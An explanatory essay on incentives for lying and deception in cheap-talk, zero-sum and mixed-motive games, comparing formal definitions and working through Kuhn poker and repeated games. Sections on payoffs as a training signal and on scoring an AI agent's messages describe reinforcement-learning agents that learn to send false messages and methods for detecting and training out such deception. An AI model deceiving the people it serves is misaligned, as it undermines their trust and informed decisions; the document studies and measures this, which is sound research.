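# When Lying Pays: Incentives for Deception in Zero-Sum and Mixed-Motive Games with Communication

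## What are zero-sum games, mixed-motive games and cheap talk?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one participant's choice depends on what the others choose. The participants, called players, can be people, firms, states, animals or computer programs. A game specifies the players, the strategies each can use, and the payoffs. A payoff is a number given to a player for each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that player prefers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid the foundations in a 1944 book, and the early theory worked best for contests like chess, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss.

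In many games, players can talk before anyone acts. Two people might talk to avoid missing each other at a station, but a player might also lie to send a rival to the wrong station. Whether a speaker gains by misleading a listener depends on the payoffs and on what the listener is willing to believe, as a very small game can show.

### One game, three sets of payoffs

A prize is on the left or the right, with equal probability. One player, the sender, sees where it is and sends a message, such as "left" or "right". The other player, the receiver, reads the message but cannot see the prize, then picks a side. The prize's location is the sender's private information. In the tables below, each cell gives the sender's payoff and then the receiver's.

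In the common-interest version, both players gain when the receiver finds the prize:

| | Receiver picks left | Receiver picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Prize on the left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Prize on the right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the opposed version, the sender wants the receiver to miss it:

| | Receiver picks left | Receiver picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Prize on the left | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Prize on the right | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

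The payoffs in each cell here add up to zero, so this is a zero-sum game. Adding 1 to all of the sender's payoffs would make every cell add up to 1 without changing anyone's best choice, so that constant-sum game is strategically equivalent.

In the commission version, the sender again gets 1 when the receiver finds the prize, but also collects a commission of 2 whenever the receiver goes left:

| | Receiver picks left | Receiver picks right |
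|---|---|---|
| Prize on the left | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Prize on the right | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The sender always wants the receiver to go left, while the receiver wants to go wherever the prize is, so they agree only when the prize is on the left. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give a hiring example with the same structure. A firm wants to put a worker, Sally, in a demanding job only if she is able, but Sally wants that job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better.

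The economist Thomas Schelling supplied the usual way of arranging such games. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a book that first came out in 1960, complained that game theory had treated the zero-sum game as its starting point when it was really an extreme case. At the other extreme he put the game of pure coordination, in which the players rank all outcomes alike. Everything in between he called a mixed-motive game, meaning that each player is partly the other's partner and partly the other's opponent. (The phrase does not mean that players are confused about what they want.)

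Schelling's test for a mixed-motive game plots each outcome as a point, with one player's payoff on each axis. In pure coordination, both payoffs rise together, while in pure conflict, the points lie on a downward-sloping line. A mixed-motive game has at least one pair of points between which both payoffs rise and at least one pair between which one rises and the other falls. The commission version is mixed-motive because both players gain in moving from (0, 0) to (3, 1), but the sender gains and the receiver loses in moving from (1, 1) to (2, 0).

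On this account, pure conflict requires the falling line to be straight, because two players who rank the outcomes in exactly opposite order might still both prefer a safe middle outcome to a coin toss between the extremes. Schelling also pointed out that a chance to threaten damage or offer compensation turns a pure conflict into a mixed game, since it adds outcomes that lie off the line.

### Cheap talk, equilibrium and babbling

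None of the three tables has an entry for the message. Saying "left" does not itself reduce the sender's payoff or commit anyone to a move, and the receiver cannot check it before choosing. Such messages are cheap talk, which Farrell and Rabin define as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages".

Farrell and Rabin think that cheap talk can be believable and that the opposite conclusion rests on a verbal confusion. Messages don't affect payoffs directly, but the receiver acts on them, and that action does affect payoffs. In the common-interest version, a sender who misdirects a trusting receiver forgoes a payoff of 1.

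Game theorists predict what rational players would do by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Here, the sender's strategy assigns a message to each possible location of the prize, and the receiver's strategy assigns a side to each message. In *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course notes, Wolitzky (2024) states what equilibrium requires in a game with private information. The sender's message must be the best one given how the receiver will respond. The receiver's choice must be the best one given the receiver's beliefs, and those beliefs must follow from the sender's strategy by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability based on evidence.

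Now suppose that the sender always names the true side and the receiver always follows. With common interests this is an equilibrium, since any change by either player turns a sure 1 into a possible 0. In the opposed version it is not, because a sender who is believed can get 1 instead of −1 by naming the wrong side. It is not an equilibrium in the commission version either, because when the prize is on the right, an honest message earns the sender 1 and a false "left" earns 2. If the commission were 0.5, the false message would earn only 0.5, and honesty would again be an equilibrium.

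Every cheap-talk game also has an equilibrium in which messages have no effect. If the receiver ignores all messages and picks whichever side looks best without them, the sender gets the same payoff from every message and loses nothing by choosing one at random, regardless of where the prize is. Random messages carry no information, so the receiver loses nothing by ignoring them. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. The argument doesn't depend on the payoffs, so it applies to all three tables. An equilibrium in which messages do depend on the facts is called informative.

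In the common-interest version, babbling is wasteful because the receiver finds the prize only half the time, so each player averages 0.5 when both could have 1. Farrell and Rabin call babbling "absurd" in a case like this, because people who share a language start from the usual meaning of a sentence and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. I can be right to doubt a salesman and still understand what he says. Their argument seems fair for people, but it carries less weight for players who have no common language and have to build one from nothing, since they could use "swordfish" as easily as "left" to mean left.

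When interests conflict, babbling is harder to dismiss. Wolitzky notes that talk changes nobody's payoff in a zero-sum game, and that no informative equilibrium exists when a sender always wants the receiver to take the same one of two actions, as in the commission version. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) showed that biased senders can still convey some information in richer settings.

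### When a message carries information

In this literature, a signal carries "information" about the world when the probability of some state of the world, given the signal, differs from its probability without the signal. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) takes this definition from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Information in this sense has little to do with whether a sentence is true.

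Suppose a sender always says "left" when the prize is on the left, and also says "left" half the time when it is on the right. The receiver will hear "left" in three quarters of all games, truthfully in one half and falsely in one quarter. A rational receiver who knows the sender's habits will therefore raise the probability that the prize is on the left from 1/2 to 2/3 after hearing "left". The sender says "right" only when it is true, so hearing "right" lowers that probability to zero. Both messages carry information, but "right" carries more. Skyrms measures the change for each state by the base-2 logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. For the message "left", this is about +0.42 for the prize being on the left and about −0.58 for it being on the right.

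On this definition, a sender who always names the wrong side is exactly as informative as one who always names the right side, as long as the receiver knows which of the two is talking. Shea and colleagues point out that the information in a signal stays the same even if the receiver always responds with the worst possible act. Under babbling, a message carries no information because it does not change the probabilities at all.

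A rational receiver's revised probabilities, averaged over all the messages that might arrive, must always equal the original probability. In the example, the average is 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 1/2, the same as the original. A sender can therefore make the receiver more confident on some occasions only by making the receiver less confident on others.

### Costly signals, evidence and binding rules

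Three other kinds of communication are easy to confuse with cheap talk, and each relaxes one of its conditions.

A costly signal is an action that the sender bears a cost to take. The standard example is the economist Michael Spence's account of education. In the simplest model in his *Signaling, Screening, and Information* (1981), schooling teaches nothing useful but costs able workers less. Suppose an able worker produces 2 and a less able one produces 1, employers pay workers what they expect them to produce, and a year of school costs the able worker 0.5 and the less able worker 1. If employers pay 2 to anyone with a year and a half of schooling and 1 to everyone else, the able worker studies, because that nets 1.25 rather than 1. The less able worker would net only 0.5 by studying, so does not. Employers can treat schooling as evidence of ability because it costs the able worker less.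 If it cost both workers the same, either both would want it or neither would.

Verifiable evidence is a message that the sender can withhold but cannot fake. Suppose the sender in the commission version has a dated photograph of the prize, and the receiver knows this. When the prize is on the left, the sender shows the photograph. When the prize is on the right, the sender would prefer to keep quiet, but the receiver can infer the location from the silence, because the sender would have shown the photograph if the prize were on the left.

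The last kind is a message sent under a rule that the sender fixes in advance and cannot change. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, give the example of a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted and a judge who wants the correct verdict. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty, so without further information the judge acquits everyone. The prosecutor may design the investigation but must report whatever it finds. His best design returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three sevenths of the innocent ones, which is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60 percent of cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge reasons correctly, yet convicts 60 percent of defendants knowing that 70 percent of all defendants are innocent. Without the duty to report the findings, the prosecutor would announce "guilty" every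 time and the judge would ignore the reports.

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, built a laboratory game in which they varied whether the sender could misreport and how likely the sender was to be bound by a reporting rule chosen in advance. Depending on these two settings, the game becomes cheap talk, disclosure of evidence or persuasion under commitment. In theory, a more binding rule makes messages more informative when senders can misreport, but less informative when they can only conceal, because the rule lets them commit to being vague. Subjects' behavior shifted in both predicted directions, though some senders acted as if they could not commit at all.

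### Talk about plans

What players say doesn't change where the prize is. But players also talk about what they are going to do, and the speaker can still make those statements true or false. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for such a message. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it.

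The message "I'm off to Eatery 2" passes both tests when the speaker wants company at dinner. A promise of high effort in a prisoner's dilemma fails both. In their example, two partners get 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if both slack. If only one works hard, that partner gets 5 and the slacker gets 8. Each does better by slacking whatever the other does, so the speaker has no reason to keep the promise but would still like it believed.

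A message can also pass one test and fail the other, as in an example that Farrell and Rabin take from the game theorist Robert Aumann. Two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If they split up, the stag hunter gets 0 and the rabbit hunter gets 8. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because if the other hunter believes it and hunts stag, the speaker does best to hunt stag too. But a speaker who secretly plans to hunt rabbits also wants to be believed, since that raises the speaker's payoff from 7 to 8. Aumann concluded that the message is worthless. Farrell and Rabin take his argument seriously but suspect that talk would still help the hunters a good deal, and the payoffs alone are not enough to determine who is right.

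### Payoffs as a training signal

All of this matters even if the players don't reason. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and is updated to repeat higher-reward actions more often. In self-play, copies of the same program fill the other roles, so each copy learns against opponents or partners that are learning too. When the reward is the game's payoff, the payoff table determines which messages training strengthens. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) notes that simple learners of this kind can coordinate in sender-receiver games. In the commission version, a sender facing a receiver that still follows the word "left" earns 2 for a false "left" and 1 for a true "right", so the false message becomes more frequent even though no one instructed the program to lie. The receiver's updates counter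 this, because each wasted trip to the left makes it less likely to follow the message.

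## What counts as a lie, and what as deception, in a game?

A message can be a lie only if it has a literal meaning that comes from outside the game. The payoff tables don't make "left" mean left, so they can't by themselves show that a program is lying when it says "left" and the prize is on the right. In the honest equilibrium of the common-interest version, the two words can be swapped, so that the sender says "right" for a prize on the left and the receiver goes left on hearing "right". Both players earn what they earned before, and neither gains by changing strategy alone. Because of this symmetry, Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, treats the meaning of signals in such games as purely conventional. In an equilibrium, a message gets its meaning from how the players use it.

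People get literal meanings from a shared language and can understand a sentence without believing it. *Meaningful Talk* (Streb and Torrens, 2011) includes this distinction between understanding and believing in its model of communication.

Animals and newly trained programs have no dictionary that defines their signals. For these cases, Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, propose determining a signal's meaning from the situations in which sender and receiver want the same thing. Under this proposal, "Louis Vuitton" means the real brand even if most uses of the name come from street vendors selling fakes.

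They also simulated how a lie could develop from an honest code, using the example of capuchin monkeys, which sometimes give false predator alarms to steal food. A sender and a receiver first learned an alarm signal from scratch, while both benefited if the receiver fled only from real predators. The sender was then able to raise a false alarm safely in a quarter of plays. It typically learned to lie in those plays, with a success rate of about 90 percent, and the alarm usually kept its meaning. When these opportunities were much more frequent, lying eventually destroyed that meaning.

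### Lies without deception, and deception without lies

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines lying for messages with fixed literal meanings. Each message means that the true state of the world belongs to some set of possible states. It is a lie if the sender believes that the true state is outside the set, and the whole truth if the set contains only the true state. These definitions do not depend on payoffs, motives or the receiver's reaction.

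Many philosophers also require an intent to deceive. Sobel's definition, which doesn't, has some support from an experiment by the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay. They wrote eight stories that varied whether a statement was false, whether the speaker thought it was false, and whether the speaker meant to deceive. All three factors affected readers' judgments, but the four statements readers most often called lies were the four that the speaker believed were false.

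Deception depends on what the receiver comes to believe. In the usual sense, a sender deceives by leaving the receiver with a false or less accurate belief, to the sender's own advantage. Sobel drops the advantage and compares the message with others that the sender could have sent. Message *m* is deceptive if there is another message *n* that would have left the true state with some positive probability, and

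beliefs after *m* = *p* × (beliefs after *n*) + (1 − *p*) × (beliefs that rule out the truth),

where *p* is at least 0 and less than 1. In other words, the receiver ends up where *n* would have led, with some pure error mixed in. With only two possible states, this just means that *m* gives the truth a lower probability than *n* would have.

Suppose that every seller adds 2 points to a product's true quality score and that buyers know it. A product that deserves a 5 is advertised as a 7, and buyers subtract 2 to get the true score, so the sellers' lies deceive no one. Sobel calls this "puffery" and gives inflated letters of recommendation as another example. If an honest newcomer then advertises a 5, buyers will take the product for a 3, so the newcomer misleads them by telling the truth.

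Telling that truth hurts the speaker, but telling other truths can help. Suppose half of all senders are friends, who always tell the truth, and half are enemies, who at first tell the truth half the time. A receiver who checks the first report and finds it true should raise the probability of facing a friend from 1/2 to 2/3. An enemy who told the truth has gained trust to exploit later, a strategy that Sobel analyzed in an earlier model of credibility.

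The number of lies is also a poor measure of how much receivers learn. Sobel proves that in any cheap-talk equilibrium where the receiver reacts to messages, relabeling the messages can make the sender lie in every state without changing any outcome.

### How can a sender deceive a rational receiver?

A receiver who takes messages at face value is easy to deceive, but one who knows the sender's habits and applies Bayes' rule is harder to deceive, because their probabilities are right on average. In a passage Sobel quotes, the economists Navin Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani concluded that the false beliefs involved in deception are "clearly incompatible with traditional equilibrium analysis".

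But a receiver whose beliefs are right on average can still be misled on a particular occasion. In the earlier example, the sender always says "left" when the prize is on the left, and says it half the time when the prize is on the right. After hearing "left", the receiver gives the left a probability of 2/3, which is right on average. But in a quarter of all games that message is false, and it lowers the receiver's probability for the true side from 1/2 to 1/3. An honest "right" would have made the receiver certain. In those games the sender has deceived the receiver, even though the receiver made no mistake.

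The receiver still does better by following this sender's messages, which leads to the prize in three quarters of all games, compared with half when the receiver ignores them. Sobel makes the same point about informative equilibria in general, where the receiver knows that some messages will mislead but can avoid this only by ignoring all of them.

This sender is not in equilibrium in the commission version, because it would earn more by saying "left" every time. Occasional lying can be stable if receivers sometimes check. Sobel discusses a model by Kristóf Madarász in which the sender is rewarded for a favorable report and penalized if an audit exposes it as false. If the reward is 1, the penalty is 4 and receivers audit a quarter of favorable reports, a false report earns 1 − 4 × 1/4 = 0 on average. An honest unfavorable report also earns 0, so the sender is willing to lie some of the time.

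### Definitions that need no intention

Skyrms wanted a definition of deception that would cover signals nobody supposes are intentional, such as those sent by bacteria. Fallis and Lewis quote the definition from his 2010 book in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*. A signal is misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. A misleading signal is deceptive if the sender uses it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense. Skyrms measures both the sender's gain and the receiver's loss against what would have happened if the receiver had known the truth.

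Fallis and Lewis like the outline of Skyrms's definition but think it counts too many signals as misleading. If a ball is under one of three cups and you find the third cup empty, you raise the probability of each of the others from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those two is the wrong cup, so Skyrms's definition treats the empty cup as a misleading signal. Fallis and Lewis instead call a signal misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez similarly objects that Skyrms's definition counts some perfectly cooperative signaling as deceptive.

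They also want the sender's benefit to explain why the signal occurs. In one of their games, a misleading signal earns the sender 4, more than the 0 the sender would get if the receiver knew the truth. But another signal, which misleads nobody, would earn 12. Skyrms would have to call the first signal deceptive, although it may be an accident that learning would soon eliminate. Finally, they drop the requirement that the receiver lose, partly because people tell white lies to spare each other's feelings.

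Their version has an awkward consequence of its own. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Suppose a male starts out giving a 10 percent chance to a mate nearby, 5 percent to a predator and 85 percent to neither, and that mates and predators always flash. After a flash, the chances are 2/3 for a mate and 1/3 for a predator. If a predator sent it, the probability the male gives to the truth has risen from 5 to 33 percent, so he is better informed than before, even though the flash lures him to be eaten.

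Fallis and Lewis at first accepted that this mimicry is not deception once males have adjusted to it. They changed their minds in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, which proposes an account of what signals mean on which the male is still misled. Skyrms and Barrett reach the same conclusion by giving the flash the meaning it has between real mates, which makes the predator's flash false. Fallis and Lewis seem right to have changed their minds, because a definition that excludes the standard example of animal deception has probably left something out, in this case literal content.

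### A definition that does need intention

In 2023, Francis Ward and colleagues reintroduced intention into the definition of deception, in a form that applies to programs. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the definition, under which a sender deceives a receiver about a proposition if the sender intentionally causes the receiver's decision, the receiver believes the proposition, the proposition is false, and the sender does not believe it.

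"Belief" and "intention" here refer only to behavior. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as it would after observing that the proposition was true, and would act differently after observing that it was false. An agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. The test is whether the agent would be willing to switch to the other policy if the outcome were already guaranteed.

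Their example is a war game. A player is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and chooses to defend or retreat. An opponent sees that choice and wants to attack only a weak player. The player gets 2 for not being attacked, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. In equilibrium the player always defends, and the opponent attacks only after a retreat. A weak player gets 2 by defending, but if it retreated it would be attacked and get 1. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the weak player would retreat and get 3. It therefore defends to prevent the attack, and the opponent acts as though it were strong, so all the conditions for deception hold.

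### Four test cases

This bluff divides the definitions, as do three other cases:

| | Is it a lie? | Sobel | Skyrms | Fallis and Lewis | Ward and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff: a weak player defends, as every weak player does | No | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Not deceptive | Deceptive |
| Half-truth: a true message that leaves two possibilities open | No | Deceptive only if a fuller message would have worked | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Not deceptive |
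| Evasion: a seller dodges a question that every seller dodges | No | Deceptive if an honest answer would have worked | Not deceptive | Not deceptive | Deceptive |
| Promise: a promise of 5 from someone who plans to give 8 | Yes | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Deceptive only if the promiser gains | Deceptive only if meant to change the hearer's decision |

In the war game, the opponent thinks the player is strong with probability 0.9 both before and after the move. Skyrms, Fallis and Lewis compare the later belief with the earlier one, so they find nothing misleading. Sobel instead compares the later belief with what a retreat would have revealed. These accounts disagree less about a poker bluff. Players with weak hands bluff only some of the time, so a big bet makes a strong hand look more likely.

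The half-truth comes from a game by Fallis and Lewis in which a female animal is equally likely to be terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, and a male chooses where to mate. An amphibious female truthfully signals that she is not aquatic. The male goes to the beach, which gives her 10 and him 8. If he had known she was amphibious, he would have chosen the water, which would have given her 2 and him 10. Skyrms's conditions for deception all hold, but the signal only rules out one possibility, as the empty cup does. The male also doesn't act on a false belief, because he picks the beach when he is unsure whether she is terrestrial or amphibious.

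In the same game, Fallis and Lewis do find deception in an equilibrium where amphibious females sometimes claim to be terrestrial, which lowers the probability of the truth from 1/3 to 2/9. The male still goes to the beach, and the deception changes neither player's payoff.

For the evasion, suppose that nine houses in ten are dry, that buyers buy unless they learn of damp, and that every seller asked about damp praises the view instead. The buyer's probability of a dry house stays at 0.9, just as in the war game. Fallis and Lewis would call this keeping someone in the dark. But the seller of a damp house praised the view to get a sale that an honest answer would have lost. If only sellers of damp houses dodged the question, buyers could tell from the dodge that the house was damp.

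The generous promise is a lie only if the speaker already planned to break it. Someone who meant to give 5 and later changed their mind has broken a commitment without lying, and a record of announcements and actions can't distinguish the two cases. Under Skyrms's definition, the lie isn't deception, because the hearer loses nothing.

### Scoring an AI agent's messages

To count lies, an evaluator needs the agent's messages, their literal meanings and a record of what the agent knew, but no listener. To apply Skyrms's definition of deception, or Fallis and Lewis's, the evaluator must also work out how often the agent sends each message in each state, what a listener would conclude, and what the agent gains. Sobel's definition requires knowing what the listener would have believed after other messages. To apply Ward and colleagues' definition, the evaluator must rerun the game with the listener's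 decision held fixed.

Sometimes the choice of definition makes little difference. In a second game by Sahbane and colleagues, an agent reports which of three equally likely numbers came up, and a listener bets on it. In one game in ten, the agent earns more if the listener bets on the next number instead. An agent that misreports only in those games keeps the listener's trust, and each false report lowers the probability the listener gives the true number from 1/3 to 1/10. These false reports are lies, and they count as deception under the definitions given by Skyrms, by Fallis and Lewis, and by Ward and colleagues. Sobel's definition excludes them on a technicality. A false report rules out one wrong number that would have kept a probability of 1/10 after an honest report, so the listener's beliefs are not simply those an honest report would produce with some error mixed in.

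Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks a policy in every possible setting of a game and rejects it if the agent deceives in any of them. Agents trained with this check reached the best honest policy in both games. Another method, which cuts the agent's influence on the listener during training, worked in the war game but left the agent with nothing to learn in the number game, where influence was the only way to get any reward. An exhaustive check is practical only for very small games, and its yes-or-no result does not distinguish an agent that deceives rarely from one that deceives constantly.

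Lying can become more frequent while deception becomes less frequent. In the commission version, a sender that says "left" in half of the games with the prize on the right lies in a quarter of all games and misleads the receiver each time. If training leads it to always say "left", it lies in half of all games, but a receiver that has learned this ignores the message and is no longer deceived. An evaluator who counted only lies would conclude that the agent had become twice as bad, and one who measured only the receiver's beliefs would miss that the agent will still deceive any receiver that trusts it.

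## Can a player inform or deceive an opponent in a two-player zero-sum game?

In any equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, cheap talk doesn't change either player's expected payoff. The proof relies only on what each player can guarantee alone.

### The proof

Suppose the sender knows some fact, the receiver reads the sender's message and then acts, and their payoffs always add up to zero. Let *v* be the highest average payoff the receiver can get by acting without a message.

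1. The receiver can ignore every message and take the action that earns *v* on average. Nothing the sender says affects this. Since no player in an equilibrium can gain by changing strategy, the receiver must already be getting at least *v*.
2. The sender can choose messages at random, regardless of the facts. The receiver then learns nothing and can't average more than *v*, so the sender gets at least −*v*. In an equilibrium the sender must therefore already be getting at least −*v*.
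3. Because the payoffs add up to zero, a sender who gets at least −*v* leaves the receiver with at most *v*. With step 1, this means that the receiver gets exactly *v* and the sender exactly −*v*.

These are also the payoffs from babbling. If both players act after the message, *v* becomes the value of the game without talk, which is the average payoff that one player can guarantee and the other can prevent them from exceeding. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has such a value. Each player can ignore the talk and use the strategy that secures this value, so the same three steps work. When only the receiver acts, step 1 also holds for a sender who can commit to a reporting rule in advance, so commitment doesn't help the sender either.

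*Deceived while Rational?* (Crawford, 2019) gives a more intuitive argument. If a message were informative, the receiver would use it to do better, and the sender would lose whatever the receiver gained. The sender would therefore prefer to say something uninformative.

The opposed version of the prize game shows how much the sender would lose. The receiver gets 1 for finding the prize and −1 for missing it, and the sender gets the reverse. Without talk the receiver can only guess, so *v* = 0. Let *p* be how often the sender says "left" when the prize is on the left, and *q* how often the sender says it when the prize is on the right. A receiver who knows these habits responds to each message by going to the side that produces it more often, and finds the prize with probability

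½ max(*p*, *q*) + ½ max(1 − *p*, 1 − *q*) = ½ (1 + |*p* − *q*|).

The receiver therefore wins |*p* − *q*| on average, and the sender loses the same amount. An honest sender (*p* = 1, *q* = 0) loses 1 every time, and so does one who always lies (*p* = 0, *q* = 1), because the receiver does the opposite of what the message suggests. The sender breaks even on average only by babbling (*p* = *q*).

A sender can also exploit a receiver whose response depends on the message. If the receiver goes left with probability *r* after "left" and *s* after "right", a sender who knows this can pick whichever message is more likely to send the receiver the wrong way. The receiver then loses |*r* − *s*| on average, so in equilibrium the receiver must respond to both messages the same way.

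### What the result leaves open

The proof limits only payoffs, so information can still pass between the players if it makes no difference to what they earn. Suppose the prize is on the left with probability 0.8. The sender could use two messages equally often, one raising that probability to 0.9 and the other lowering it to 0.7. The receiver goes left in either case, so the sender has no reason to prefer either message. This equilibrium is informative by the usual definition, but each player gets the same payoff as under babbling. Crawford says that the message in a zero-sum game must be uninformative, which is slightly too strong. Wolitzky says more precisely that every equilibrium has the same payoffs as babbling.

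Wolitzky also warns that the result does not extend to players who merely rank the outcomes in opposite order. To see why, take the constant-sum version of the prize game, in which the receiver gets 1 for finding the prize and the sender gets 1 if the receiver misses it. Now let the receiver choose to settle instead of guessing. A settlement gives both players 0.9 if it is good and 0.1 if it is poor. The two kinds are equally likely, and only the sender knows which is on offer. Each cell gives the sender's payoff and then the receiver's:

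| | Good settlement | Poor settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver picks the prize's side | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Receiver settles | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| Receiver picks the other side | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

In both columns, the receiver ranks the three outcomes from top to bottom, and the sender ranks them in reverse. Without talk, settling and guessing are each worth 0.5 on average to both players. Suppose the sender reports honestly whether the settlement is good but says nothing about where the prize is. The receiver settles if the report is "good" and otherwise picks a side by tossing a coin. Lying would lower the sender's payoff from 0.9 to 0.5 when the settlement is good and from 0.5 to 0.1 when it is poor. Honesty is an equilibrium here, and it raises both players' average payoffs from 0.5 to 0.7.

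The theorem also assumes two players, because with three or more, two of them may have something useful to tell each other. It describes equilibria, which programs that learn by trial and error may never reach.

### Bluffing with a bet

Poker is a zero-sum game in which players routinely deceive each other, mainly by betting. A bet isn't cheap talk, because it changes how much each player can win or lose. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), Kuhn reduced the game to three cards so that he could solve it completely.

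The cards are numbered 1, 2 and 3. Each player puts 1 unit in the pot (the ante) and draws a card. The first player bets 1 more or passes. After a pass, the second player can bet or pass. A player who faces a bet can call it by adding 1, or fold and lose the ante. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. Nobody should call with a 1 or fold a 3, so the interesting decisions are when to bluff by betting with a 1 and when to call with a 2.

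Suppose that the first player has passed and holds a 2. The second player is equally likely to hold a 1 or a 3, always bets with a 3, and bluffs with a 1 at some rate *x*. Calling wins 2 from a bluffer and loses 2 to a 3, while folding loses 1. Calling and folding are equally good when

(2*x* − 2) / (1 + *x*) = −1, which gives *x* = 1/3.

If the second player bluffed more often than this, the first player would call every time and the bluffs would lose money. If the second player bluffed less often, the first player would always fold a 2, and the second player would do better to bluff with every 1. One third is therefore the only stable rate. It makes a quarter of the second player's bets bluffs, because they bet on every 3 and on one in three 1s.

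The same kind of calculation gives the other rates. The first player can bet with a 3 at any rate *g* from 0 to 1, as long as the other two rates match it:

| Decision | Optimal probability |
|---|---|
| First player bets with a 3 | *g* |
| First player bluffs with a 1 | *g*/3 |
| First player calls with a 2 after passing | (1 + *g*)/3 |
| Second player bluffs with a 1 after a pass | 1/3 |
| Second player calls with a 2 | 1/3 |

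With these strategies, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a unit per hand. Kuhn attributed this loss to the disadvantage of acting first.

The second player's bet informs the first player and sometimes misleads them. A first player holding a 2 initially assigns probability 1/2 to the second player holding a 3, and raises it to 3/4 after the bet. If the bet is a bluff, the probability the first player assigns to the second player's actual card has fallen from 1/2 to 1/4. If the first player then folds, the bluffer wins a pot they would have lost in a showdown.

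Saying "I have a 3" couldn't reliably make the opponent fold, because the second player would then say it with every card and the opponent would learn to ignore it. A bet is different because a player who bets with a 1 loses an extra unit whenever the opponent calls, while a player with a 3 wants the opponent to call.

Against an opponent who plays optimally, bluffing helps a player win more on the hands where they really have a 3. Because some bets are bluffs, the opponent has to call with a 2 some of the time, and the player with a 3 wins more from those calls. The bluffs themselves earn nothing, since a second player holding a 1 loses 1 on average whether they bet or pass. We can use Kuhn's payoff table to calculate what bluffing is worth. If neither player could bluff, the game would be even. If only the first player could, they would win 1/18 per hand on average. If the second player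 can bluff, the first player loses 1/18 per hand on average, whether or not they bluff too.

Kuhn also varied the size of the bet. With an ante of *a* and a bet of *b*, the second player's bluffing rate is *b*/(2*a* + *b*) when the bet is less than twice the ante, so with a bet of half the ante, the second player bluffs one time in five. When the bet is twice the ante, the solution no longer requires bluffing. In that solution, the first player always passes at the start, so a second player with a 1 is equally likely to face a 2 or a 3. A bluff gains 2*a* if the opponent folds a 2 and loses an extra *b* if the opponent calls with a 3. When *b* = 2*a*, these amounts are equal, so bluffing gains nothing on average even if the opponent folds every 2.

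### Hiding and revealing knowledge through play

In Kuhn's game a hand ends after a few moves. If the players meet repeatedly, each move can reveal information that the opponent will use later. In the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied the simplest version of this problem. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) explains it with three examples. There are two equally likely payoff tables, A and B, and only the informed player knows which one applies. The same table is used in every round. Each player sees the other's moves but not the payoffs, and both care only about their long-run average payoff.

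In one example, the informed player earns 1 if the two players' choices lead to the top left cell in table A or the bottom right cell in table B, and 0 otherwise. Playing top in A and bottom in B would reveal the table on the first move, and the opponent would then avoid the cell worth 1. The informed player does best to ignore what they know and choose each row with equal probability, which earns an average of 1/4 per round. In another example, the informed player loses 1 in the only nonzero cells but can avoid them by choosing the correct row, whatever the opponent does, so they should use their knowledge openly.

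The third example is the most interesting, because both of these plans fail. The informed player chooses the row, the opponent chooses the column, and each cell gives the informed player's payoff:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table A, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table A, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table B, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table B, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

An opponent who knows the table plays middle when it is A and left when it is B, so full disclosure earns the informed player 0. An opponent who has learned nothing plays right, where the 2s and −2s cancel, so full secrecy also earns 0.

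The informed player does best by giving a hint that is only partly reliable. At the start, the informed player picks the top row with probability 3/4 in table A and 1/4 in table B, and then plays the chosen row forever. After seeing the top row, the opponent assigns table A a probability of 3/4. The three columns then give the informed player an average of 3, 1 and 1 per round, so the informed player gets at least 1 whichever column the opponent chooses. The same reasoning applies to the bottom row. In a quarter of all games, the row indicates the wrong table.

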